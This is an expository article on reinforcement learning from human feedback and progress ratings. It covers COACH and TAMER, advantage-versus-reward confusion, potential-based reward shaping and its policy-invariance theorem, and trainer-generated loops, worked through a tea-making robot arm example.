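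Suppose three actions have long-run returns of 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle action has an advantage of about +0.5 for a learner that nearly always picks the worst action, but about −0.5 for one that nearly always picks the best. Praise for the best action also fades towards 0 as the learner adopts it, so a trainer can gradually stop giving feedback.

Researchers tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. An older algorithm called TAMER learned three of the five. TAMER treats feedback as a fixed score for each action, learns to predict that score and picks the action with the highest prediction. In one trial, the trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, and later rewarded it only once for the same behaviour.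 The single reward was smaller than TAMER's estimate, so the estimate fell and the robot drove off. The trainer was one of the researchers, so these trials show that COACH can work, but not how well it would work with other trainers.

Progress ratings should not fade in this way. If raters follow the path condition, lifting the cup raises the rating by the same amount for an expert arm as for a beginner. COACH can still use feedback that doesn't fade, because the mathematics allows feedback to include any amount that depends on the state but not on the action. A rise in the rating could therefore serve as feedback, provided the rating is close to a value. But raters might not follow the condition. Someone who has watched the arm fail repeatedly may give extra credit for its first successful grasp, as the dog trainers did for the detour. Yu and colleagues' online raters watched fixed recordings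 rather than a learner that improved, so their results can't show whether raters do this.

### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

An engineer can't be sure in advance which kind of feedback people will give. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares learners under three kinds: the task's immediate reward, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the trainer's intended policy, and the advantage.

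The original COACH ignores the discount factor γ. For example, suppose going left gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right gives 10 immediately. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH behaves as if γ were 1. A variant, E-COACH, gives less weight to feedback that comes later in an episode, and it provably converges under all three kinds of feedback.

Each learner was tested in a simulated 10 × 10 grid for ten runs of 150 episodes. E-COACH and Q-learning, which treats feedback as reward and estimates its long-run total, earned high reward with every kind of feedback. TAMER did poorly with immediate reward because it doesn't account for future rewards, and it also had trouble with advantages. Shah and colleagues note that TAMER did well with advantages in other experiments, and that people rarely give immediate reward as feedback.

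The proof for 1-or-0 feedback has a practical gap because it assumes the learner keeps receiving a 1 for every correct action forever. If the episode ends at the goal instead, a learner one step away gets 1 for finishing but a discounted total of about 9.7 for stepping away and back indefinitely, with γ = 0.95. Neither E-COACH nor Q-learning fell into this loop in the experiment, but the proof doesn't rule it out. The comparison also used consistent, computer-generated feedback and didn't include a progress level as a fourth kind of feedback.

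### When an advantage serves as a reward

Engineers often show people two clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and learn a reward function from the answers. The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip with more reward. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) argue that people prefer the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour. If so, the method learns the advantage relative to the best policy, and the engineer makes what may be a common mistake by training a learner on it as if it were a reward.

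Using a perfectly learned advantage as the reward does no harm. In every state, the best action scores 0 and every worse action scores below 0, so the highest possible total is 0, and a learner can reach it only by always choosing a best action. The discount factor therefore doesn't change which actions are best. Learning is also faster, because the immediate reward is enough to identify the best action. In 100 small grid worlds, Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

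The trouble comes from errors in the learned numbers. Adding the same amount to every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, so the data don't determine that amount. For the faultless tea-making arm with γ = 0.9, each correct step should score 0, hovering at the start −0.06, and smashing the cup at the start −0.59. Two small shifts change the best plan:

- **Add 0.2 to every step.** Making the tea returns 0.94 and hovering forever returns 1.41, so the arm never begins.
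- **Subtract 0.2 from every step.** Making the tea returns −0.94 and smashing the cup immediately returns −0.79, so the arm smashes the cup to end the episode.

Knox and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,080 training runs. The learner avoided ending the episode when some loop of behaviour had a positive total reward, and tried to end it when every loop had a negative total. This did no damage if the best policy did the same.

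Knox and colleagues' main remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of an episode, where nothing happens and the score should be 0. In 30 grid worlds, this brought the best score in each state closer to 0 and greatly improved the policies, although some bias remained. A simpler solution is to pick the action with the highest advantage without adding up the scores. They suggest this helps explain why fine-tuning language models on human preferences works well. Engineers usually treat each reply as a separate task, so the scores don't add up over a conversation.

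The experiments used artificial preferences designed to follow the advantage, so they show what happens if people judge this way. The case that people do judge this way rests on earlier work.

### Means and ends

Using a value as a reward does more harm than using an advantage as one, which often does little. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies reward functions that confuse terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which they want because they lead to something else. A state that is only a means has a low reward and a high value, so rewarding an agent for reaching high-value states treats means as if they were ends. The paper builds on an earlier model by Marklund and Van Roy, in which people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it stops.

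The example has three states. The learner spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. When an attempt succeeds, the learner moves to an instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a reward of M and returns it to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the paper's illustrative figures, the best policy keeps cycling through the states. A cycle takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and brings one reward of −1 and one of 20, for an average of 1.12 per step. If the common state's value is set to 0, the formulas in the longer version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), give the instrumental state a value of 16.8 and the goal a value of 18.9. The two values are close because the goal is only one step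 beyond the instrumental state.

If the learner receives these values as rewards, it gets 16.8 per step by staying in the instrumental state and only 2.1 by going round. So it stays, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get.

A partial mix-up can be enough. Let the learner's reward be

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

With the same M and ε, the learner gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.13. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any β above zero, the learner gets stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also prove that the usual way of learning rewards from preferences can completely confuse value with reward. If people consider future prospects when comparing single steps from the same state, while the method is based on the assumption that they don't, the learned reward is the value plus a constant.

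Progress ratings are high at intermediate steps by design, which makes this mistake more likely. Suppose the tea-making arm takes six steps to make each cup, then waits 15 steps for the next order. It earns a reward of 100 for each finished cup, and the engineer adds a small fraction of the current progress rating at all other steps to speed up learning. If the fraction is 7%, the arm averages 5.6 per step by making tea and 5.8 by holding a nearly finished cup at 83 forever. If orders came without a break, the fraction would have to exceed 40% for holding to earn more. The wait lowers this threshold because the arm can't finish another cup until a new order arrives, but it can stay at 83 indefinitely.

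Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-state example, but they point to a similar case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ibarz and colleagues had trained a player for the game on a reward learned from people. To complete the level, which ends the game, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the player climbed the ladder, and the trained player stayed on the top rung. An accurate advantage would have been negative for every step it spent waiting there.

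## Turning ratings into a reward

A progress rating behaves more like a value than a reward, so a learner that receives ratings directly as rewards may never finish its task. Training on ratings therefore requires a formula that converts each new rating into a reward. Different formulas can produce very different behaviour from the same ratings.

### Four rules on one task

Suppose the arm can make tea in four steps, and a rater scores the states along the way at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. At each step the arm can go forward one state, go back one state or wait. The episode ends at 100, and γ = 0.9. From the first state, the arm can also pick up a cup of cold tea left on the counter. The rater mistakes it for fresh tea and gives that state 90, and the arm can't leave it. Every other rating is accurate.

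The simplest rule pays the level: the arm receives the rating of each state it arrives in. Going straight to the end earns

25 + 0.9 × 50 + 0.81 × 75 + 0.729 × 100 = 203.65

If the arm stops at 75 and waits, it keeps receiving 75. An endless series of such payments is worth 75 / (1 − 0.9) = 750, and here the waiting starts three steps in:

25 + 45 + 60.75 + 0.729 × 750 = 677.5

Finishing earns a single reward of 100 and ends all further rewards, so the arm earns more by never finishing. Holding the cold tea earns even more, for a total of 90 / (1 − 0.9) = 900. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts and delayed endings.

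A second rule pays only rises and ignores falls. Finishing earns

25 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 85.98

The arm can instead go up to 75, which earns 67.75, and then step back to 50 and forward again forever. It gains 25 on every second step:

67.75 + 25 × 0.9⁴ / (1 − 0.9²) = 154.08

This mistake made the bicycle go in circles. Rewarding the signed change corrects it by also subtracting falls. Finishing still gives a total of 85.98, but each step back now subtracts 25, and the step forward that follows adds only 22.5 because it comes later. Stepping back and forth near the end reduces the total to 58.16. The cold tea is still a problem because it gives 90 immediately, more than the 85.98 from four rises of 25 spread over four steps.

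The last rule is potential-based shaping. Its reward is γ times the new rating, minus the old rating. The rule treats the final state's rating as 0, whatever the rater thinks of that state.

| Step | Payment | Discounted payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 0.9 × 25 − 0 = 22.5 | 22.50 |
| 25 to 50 | 0.9 × 50 − 25 = 20 | 18.00 |
| 50 to 75 | 0.9 × 75 − 50 = 17.5 | 14.18 |
| 75 to the end | 0.9 × 0 − 75 = −75 | −54.68 |
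| Total | | 0 |

Waiting at 75 also gives a total of 0. The arm gains 54.68 on the way up, then loses 7.5 for every step it waits, which adds up to 54.68 after discounting. With the cold tea, it gains 81 and then loses 9 per step, which adds up to 81 after discounting. No course of action earns anything overall, so the arm needs another reward for making tea, such as a completion reward that doesn't depend on the ratings.

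| Rule | Finish | Wait at 75 | Step back and forth (75 and 50) | Take the cold tea | Completion reward needed for finishing to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 203.65 | 677.5 | 581.58 | 900 | more than 955 |
| Rises only | 85.98 | 67.75 | 154.08 | 90 | more than 93 |
| Signed change | 85.98 | 67.75 | 58.16 | 90 | more than 5.5 |
| Potential-based | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | anything above 0 |

The last column shows why engineers can sometimes use the other rules without trouble. A large enough completion reward outweighs the distortion, but to work out how large it must be, an engineer has to know already what the arm might do instead of completing the task.

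### Why the payments cancel

Write Φ(s) for the rating of state s, and s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the arm passes through. If the arm receives the signed change, each rating after the first enters the total twice. The arm gains Φ(sₜ) on arriving, with weight γᵗ⁻¹, and loses it on leaving, one step later, with weight γᵗ. The difference is (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ), so the whole return is

(1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …] − Φ(s₀)

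The part in square brackets is the discounted sum of future ratings, which is what the arm gets when its reward is the level. Rewarding the signed change therefore amounts to rewarding the level on a smaller scale, except that a finished task counts as staying at 100 forever, so the arm no longer loses reward by finishing. In the example, the bracket is 859.75 for making the tea, and a tenth of that is 85.98.

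Rewarding the signed change also favors high ratings early on, as rewarding the level does. Suppose a slower, five-step way of making the tea has such an impressive first step that the rating jumps to 90 and stays there until the last step. This route earns 90 + 0.9⁴ × 10 = 96.56, so the arm chooses it over the four-step route. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this kind of failure, in which a robot pursues high intermediate rewards at the expense of the task, a "semantic trap". They adopted potential-based shaping to avoid it.

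With potential-based shaping, the arm gains γΦ(sₜ) on arrival instead of Φ(sₜ). The weight on arrival becomes γᵗ⁻¹ × γ = γᵗ, exactly the weight with which the arm loses the rating on leaving. Every rating in the middle cancels, and over an episode of T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

When an episode ends, the first term is 0 because the final state counts as 0. In an episode that never ends, the first term shrinks to 0 as T grows, as long as the ratings stay within fixed limits. The second term depends only on where the arm started.

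*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) splits the payment in a way that makes it easier to picture:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

Here s′ is the new state. The arm receives the signed change in rating minus (1 − γ) times the new rating, a deduction of 7.5 per step at a rating of 75. Going from 75 to 50 and back gives a discounted total of −14.25, not zero as is often claimed. Waiting at 75 for two steps gives the same total, so these rewards give the arm no reason to prefer one to the other.

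### The policy-invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this cancellation protects the best policy in general, including in tasks where the outcome of an action is uncertain. Let R be the task's own reward, let Φ be any function of the state, and let

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Then every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and the other way round.

The proof, which Klassen sets out step by step, uses the Bellman equation. Under the best policy, the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

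Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the possible next states s′ and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the average add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

Now define Q̂(s, a) as Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for a learner that receives R + F. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the shaped learner's optimal values. These differ from the original values by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in s, so the ranking of the actions does not change. The same argument with −F in place of F proves the other direction.

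The tea example makes this easy to check. With a completion reward of 100 added and the arm at 50, going forward is worth 90, waiting 81 and going back 72.9. Potential-based shaping lowers each value by exactly 50, to 40, 31 and 22.9. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how actions change the state, any added reward that isn't potential-based may lead to a worse policy. Two short trips that start and end at 50 show why. The arm can wait twice, or go forward and come back. Potential-based shaping gives −9.5 for either trip, while the signed change gives 0 for waiting and 25 − 22.5 = 2.5 for going forward and back. If moving spills a little tea and lowers the task's own reward by 1, the arm should wait, but the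 signed change makes it move. Whenever an added reward differs between trips with the same start, end and length, someone can write a task in which that difference leads to the worse choice.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, strengthened this half by showing that potential-based shaping can remain the only safe addition even when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, such as passing through a wall. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterised all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in one given task, which is a larger set than potential-based shaping. For example, the signed change with a completion reward of 6 is harmless for the tea-making arm. But checking this takes detailed knowledge of the task, and someone with that knowledge needs shaping much less.

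### A harmless reward cannot set the goal

Because a shaping reward that satisfies the theorem can't change the best policy, it can't define the task either. This is a problem for anyone who wants to teach a task through ratings.

Suppose the engineer trains the arm on potential-based shaping rewards alone. The task's own reward R is then 0 everywhere, so every policy is optimal for it. The theorem guarantees that every policy is still optimal after shaping, but this doesn't help the engineer, because making tea, waiting and holding the cold cup all have a return of 0. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the incentive to end an episode at the goal must come from the original reward, because this kind of shaping cannot create it. A myopic learner would avoid finishing, since the last step gives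 a reward of −75 and waiting gives −7.5.

If the ratings alone decide when the task is complete, potential-based shaping preserves any errors they introduce into the goal. Suppose the engineer gives a reward of 100 the first time a rating reaches 90, the cut-off that separated finished from failed attempts in Yu and colleagues' lobby study. The arm then gets 100 for picking up the cold tea in one step and 72.9 for making fresh tea in four, so it prefers the cold tea. Shaping leaves that preference unchanged, because the theorem guarantees only that R + F and R have the same optimal policies, not that R is what the engineer wanted.

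The guarantee is very useful when the completion reward comes from an independent source, such as a temperature sensor in the cup or a person who tastes the tea. Mistaken, biased or even malicious ratings can slow the arm's learning, but they can't make a bad policy optimal. Good ratings can't change which policy is optimal either. If a rater marks the arm down by 40 points for a spill, the arm loses 40 points of reward but gets them back later, as the rating recovers or when the episode ends. A preference for tidy work therefore has to go into R.

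Some designers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Tev* (2026), a method for training software agents on long tasks, uses the plain change in a progress measure as the reward, so that a half-finished attempt earns more than one that achieved nothing. As a weaker safeguard, the measure reaches its maximum exactly when an automatic checker passes the work, so any attempt that passes outscores any that fails. Discounting can undo this ordering. The cold tea scores 90 and finished tea 100, as the safeguard requires, but with γ = 0.9 the arm earns more from the cold tea. With γ = 0.99, finishing earns 98.5, more than the cold tea does. A human rater would also have to reserve 100 for tasks that really are complete, which is hard when the tea only looks fresh.

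Most recent robot work uses the ratings to guide learning and defines the goal with a separate signal. Nie and colleagues add potential-based shaping rewards, computed from a learned progress measure, to the environment's reward and set the potential of terminal states to zero. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) also combines its progress measure with a bonus for success.

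### Endings and time limits

The cancellation depends on setting the final state's potential to 0, which is easy to get wrong because a finished task has the highest rating. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the endings keep their potentials, the learner picks the ending with no reward whenever 1,000γ is greater than 100 + 10γ, which happens when γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

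The tea task has the same weakness if picking up the cold tea ends the episode. Leaving both ratings in place gives 0.9⁴ × 100 = 65.61 for making tea and 0.9 × 90 = 81 for the cold cup. A completion reward below about 21 would not make up the difference.

Grześ also rejects his own earlier remedy, which set the last shaping reward to 0 and left the potentials unchanged. The problem remains because the discounted potential of the second-to-last state is left over, and the learner can choose that state.

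Setting the final potential to 0 makes the last step look very bad to a learner that hasn't yet learned how much finishing is worth. If the completion reward is 1 and the ratings run to 100, the arm's first success gets a reward of 1 − 75 = −74. Müller and Kudenko derive that every potential should lie between 0 and the completion reward if the learner's estimates all start at 0 and the task gives a reward only at the goal. An engineer who sets the reward for finished tea to 1 should therefore divide the ratings by 100.

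Making the potential negative, with 0 at the goal, creates the opposite problem. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, a learner must reach a goal without stepping into lava. In one version, the potential is minus the fraction of the starting distance that remains, so it reaches 0 at the goal. Death also ends the episode and is also assigned a potential of 0. Halfway to the goal, a step forward gives a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava gives 0.5. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards total 1 for either success or death, so only the task's own reward separates them. The theorem holds, but early in training the learner is strongly encouraged to die. The same would happen to an arm whose potential was the rating minus 100, because smashing the cup at the start would give +100 in one step.

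Time limits count as endings too. Suppose each episode stops after ten steps, and the engineer sets the potential to 0 for finished tea but not for attempts that run out of time. An arm that waits at 75 keeps 0.9¹⁰ × 75 = 26.15 when time runs out, compared with 0 for finishing. Waiting then earns more than finishing unless the completion reward is above about 36. Grześ sets the potential to 0 wherever an attempt stops, but still uses the state's ordinary rating in attempts that pass through it.

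Setting the last rating to 0 works for learners that count no reward after the time limit. Some algorithms instead treat the limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the reward the arm would have earned by continuing. That estimate comes from shaped rewards, so it is already lower by Φ. With these algorithms, the engineer should leave the last rating in, because setting it to 0 would subtract it twice.

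The discount factor γ in the shaping formula must also match the learner's, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. Rewarding the signed change is the same as setting γ = 1, which breaks this requirement for any learner that discounts. In *Reinforcement Teaching*, Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022) reward a teaching program for the undiscounted change in its student's performance, describe this reward as potential-based and conclude that the best policy stays the same. The theorem supports that conclusion only if the learner doesn't discount and the potential at the end of the episode is handled correctly.

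### When a state gets two ratings

Human raters don't always give a state the same number twice. Whether this matters depends on how the engineer uses the two numbers.

Suppose the rater watches the arm in short clips. One clip ends with the arm at 75, and the rater says 75. The next clip opens on the same scene, but the rater says 70. If the engineer uses the first rating for the arrival and the second for the departure, the arm gains γ × 75 and loses only 70, so five points per visit, suitably discounted, no longer cancel. If this happens at every step, an arm that waits at 75 forever earns 36.45 from shaping, and one that goes straight to the end earns 3.65. Waiting is then the best policy unless the completion reward is above 45.

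The remedy is to record one rating per visit and use it for both payments. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this is enough even if the ratings change over time. Their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the learner arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. Each number still enters once as a gain and once as a loss with the same weight, so the total for an endless run is −Φ(s₀, t₀), the first rating with its sign reversed. The ratings don't need to settle down. To demonstrate this, Devlin and Kudenko used potentials that kept changing at random throughout training.

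This helps anyone who works with human raters, who get tired and revise their standards. It also makes it less important that a state get the same rating however the arm reached it. With potential-based rewards, the learner later loses any extra points that a rater adds each time the cup goes up. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the framework to potentials that depend on almost anything, including the learner's history, and again sets the potential to 0 at the last step of an episode.

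But the proof follows one run from beginning to end, while many modern learners store old steps and train on them repeatedly in random order. Suppose a rater gives some state 60 in the first week and 40 in the second, and the arm mostly tried one action there in the first week and a different one in the second. The stored shaping rewards subtract 60 for the first action and 40 for the second, so the second looks 20 points better only because the rating changed. Recalculating every stored shaping reward with the latest ratings avoids this. Bahrpeyma lists stored experience, learned value estimates and reward rescaling among the features of current systems for which the guarantee needs to be checked again.

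### Ratings as a first guess

Potential-based rewards can't affect what the arm should do, but they can affect how it learns. Q-learning and related methods keep an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action and correct it after each step. For these methods, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates and then training without shaping.

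A single update shows why. Let one arm start with all its estimates at 0 and receive shaping, and let a second start with each estimate equal to the state's rating and receive none. Both go from 50 to 75. The correction to an estimate is the reward, plus γ times the best estimate in the new state, minus the old estimate:

- with shaping: 17.5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 17.5
- with ratings as initial estimates: 0 + 0.9 × 75 − 50 = 17.5

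The corrections match, and Wiewiora proves by induction that they keep matching as long as the two learners have the same experiences. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most learners choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, so the two behave identically. The ratings serve as initial value estimates, which experience gradually replaces.

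This fits the view of a rating as a rough value. It also suggests that the ideal potential is the true value function, since a first guess that is already correct leaves little to learn. Klassen also points out that if Φ is the optimal value function, the optimal values of the shaped task are all 0.

The equivalence fails when ratings change during training, because an initial estimate can't include later changes. Devlin and Kudenko show that the two learners may then explore differently, although a single learner still learns an optimal policy under the usual conditions.

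*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) stresses that the theorem describes where learning ends up but doesn't limit how long it takes, so a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. Even a perfect potential can fail in practice. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal values as the potential in a 25 × 25 grid, which made every optimal move earn exactly 0 and every other move less. A learner whose estimates started at 0 improved quickly, but learners that started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Those that started at 1 had to try every action before they could tell which was best, and those that started at −1 tended to stick with the first mediocre action they found.

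Müller and Kudenko also point out that potential-based shaping can punish genuine progress if the progress is small. A rise from a positive rating Φ(s) earns a negative payment if it is less than

Φ(s) × (1 − γ) / γ

With γ = 0.9, a rise from 75 to 80 gives a reward of 0.9 × 80 − 75 = −3. Yu and colleagues' raters raised their scores by about 6 points between pauses in a perfect run, so with this discount factor every reward above a rating of 54 would be negative. The best policy is still the same, because standing still gives an even lower reward, but a learner that uses only the sign of each reward would treat progress as bad for almost half the task. With γ = 0.99, a 1-point rise from 75 is enough for a positive reward, and the problem largely disappears. An engineer can reduce the problem by asking for ratings less often or by using a higher discount factor.

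### Turning advice into a potential

A progress rating evaluates a state, so it can be used as a potential. Other human feedback, such as praise for moving the gripper towards the cup, evaluates an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to give this kind of feedback the same guarantee as potential-based shaping, that it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

They start with any reward R† that an adviser cares to specify, and look for a potential whose shaping payments reproduce it. The potential depends on the action as well as the state, and the learner estimates it during training, as a second value function that treats −R† as its reward. Once that estimate is correct, it satisfies

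Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average, where a′ is the next action. Rearranging gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

The left side has the form of potential-based shaping, and the right side is the adviser's reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the best policy would stay the same as long as Φ started at 0.

In their tests, the converted bonus sped up learning on the 20 × 20 grid where a plain bonus for moving right or down had trapped the learner in a cycle. The method also beat three other forms of shaping at balancing a pole on a moving cart. They tuned each method's discount factor separately, and their learner balanced the pole reliably after about 30 episodes.

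Five years later, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), including Harutyunyan, identified a mistake in the argument in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. From any time t onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the current potential. The original proof used the initial potential Φ₀, which is right only for the first state and action of the run. Subtracting a potential that depends only on the state doesn't affect which action looks best, because it shifts every action's value by the same amount. Here the potential also depends on the action, so subtracting it can change which action looks best.

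The second half of Ng and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect trouble. If the conversion succeeds, the learner receives R + R† on average, as if the engineer had added the advice directly. If the advice is a reward of 25 for every forward move, then once Φ is accurate, the arm is again rewarded for stepping back and forth near the end.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the fault on a 2 × 2 grid with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal. A learner using the original method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. Harutyunyan and colleagues had missed the fault because they tested only helpful advice. Adding Φₜ back when choosing actions restored the guarantee, but with helpful advice the corrected learner was slower than one with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ more and more negative, so the correction subtracts more from a recommended action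 than earlier rewards had added.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), doesn't alter the reward. The learner estimates the task's values and the adviser's values separately, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Because Φ learns from −R†, subtracting Φ favours the recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode. Once it reaches 0, the advice has no influence, so the learner can still find the best policy however bad the advice was. PIES learned faster than an unaided learner on both the large grid and the pole-balancing task.

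The method's weak point is its decay schedule, which an engineer has to set before knowing whether a new rater will give good or bad advice. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues chose the rate of decay to suit the advice, with the influence fading over 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one.

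## Loops that earn feedback without finishing the task

Most people who train a robot with praise and criticism press a key when they like what they see, and the learner adds up the key presses without first converting them into a potential. Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER, ran experiments with more than 250 trainers to find out how far ahead such a learner should look. The trainers graded behaviour instead of estimating progress, so the results apply to progress ratings only indirectly.

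### More praise than criticism

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, compared the praise and criticism that 46 people had given in earlier studies, 27 while teaching a program to play Tetris and 19 while teaching a simulated car to climb out of a valley. Forty-five gave more praise than criticism, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game, and even their trainers gave mostly praise.

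This generosity causes trouble when the episode ends at the goal, because the praise ends too. Knox and Stone call a loop that earns more praise than criticism a "positive circuit". With γ = 0.99, a circuit that earns an average of 0.5 per step has a discounted return of about 50. If each key press counts as 1, the trainer would have to press the praise key roughly 50 times at the goal to make finishing equally attractive.

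Earlier researchers had avoided the problem, apparently without noticing it. Designers who write their own reward functions rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. Knox and Stone looked up the discount factors in earlier systems that learned from human feedback, in some cases by emailing the researchers:

- 0.75 and 0.9 in tasks that end
- 0.7, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99 in tasks that continue indefinitely
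- 0 in TAMER

The system with a discount factor of 0.99 also discounted steeply, because it took a step every 5 milliseconds. Feedback one second ahead therefore counted for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of its original value. Nobody had pointed out or explained this pattern of steep discounting. Knox and Stone suspected that generous trainers were one cause, because a learner that gives future praise little weight has little reason to repeat a loop to collect it.

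### Circling instead of arriving

In their first test, Knox and Stone reused the feedback from the 19 people who had trained the car. They modelled each person's feedback and trained new learners to maximise the predicted feedback, with discount factors from 0 to 1. At a discount factor of 1, the learners performed as badly as possible with all 19 models, failing to reach the hilltop within the 400-step limit. At 0.99, the same happened with 18 of the 19. Yet with every model, the learner collected more predicted praise per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0.

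The original trainers had been teaching a myopic learner and might have behaved differently with a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore recruited 42 people online to each train a simulated robot live, with the robot using one of five discount factors. The robot had to find water at least 19 steps from its starting point in a 30-cell grid. Trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1, and training stopped after the robot reached the water five times or took 300 steps.

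Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone's significance tests correspond to these numbers of trainers whose robots reached the water all five times:

| Discount factor | Full successes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 7 of 8 |
| 0.9 | 5 of 10 |
| 1 | 1 of 7 |

The groups are small, but the difference between the first and the last is too large to put down to chance (p = 0.0006).

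The grid was small enough to check for loops exactly. In 35 of the 42 cases, the trainer's feedback contained at least one loop with a positive total. (Knox and Stone's 2013 paper gives 66.7% instead of 83.3%, but in their other papers 66.7% is the share of trainers who gave mostly praise.)

Some trainers seem to have adapted. With a discount factor of 0, all trainers gave more praise than criticism, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more criticism than praise. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that praise had little effect and only punishment worked. But half of the trainers who gave mostly criticism still created a loop. The seven who avoided loops all gave less than 0.63 points of praise for each point of criticism, a ratio few people would use without instruction.

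### Letting the task continue

Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, address this problem by hiding the end of the episode from the learner. When the robot reaches the goal, it moves straight back to the start, and the learner treats this as an ordinary step, so praise from the next attempt counts towards the value of finishing this one. Making all feedback negative would also prevent any loop from earning positive reward, but Knox and Stone reject this because it would give the learner an incentive to end the episode by any means, including failure.

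Suppose a trainer gives the four-step tea-making arm +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, with γ = 0.99. If the episode ends when the tea is ready, finishing earns 3.94 and stepping back and forth forever earns 25.4. If the arm immediately starts another cup, making tea earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100, while stepping back and forth still earns 25.4.

A trainer's overall generosity also stops affecting how policies rank, because adding the same amount c to the feedback at every step raises every policy's return by c / (1 − γ).

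The remedy requires the next attempt to begin promptly. The tea-making arm's task also continued, but the arm waited 15 steps for each new order, so it could still earn more by holding a nearly finished cup.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, repeated the grid experiment with the continuing task and 107 new trainers. With a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 trainers taught the robot to reach the water five times, the highest rate in any group. At 0.9, 14 of 20 trainers did so, and at 1, 12 of 23 did. They describe the learners in the 0.99 group as the first successful far-sighted learners trained on live human feedback.

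These learners had also learned more than a single route. Knox and Stone placed the successful robots in ten cells away from the usual path, and 18 of the 19 in the 0.99 group reached the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the path, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one robot in the 0.9 group, one in the group with no discounting, and none with a discount factor below 0.9. A learner that discounts steeply may therefore pick up the steps its trainer praised without learning that they lead to the goal.

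### Where the remedy falls short

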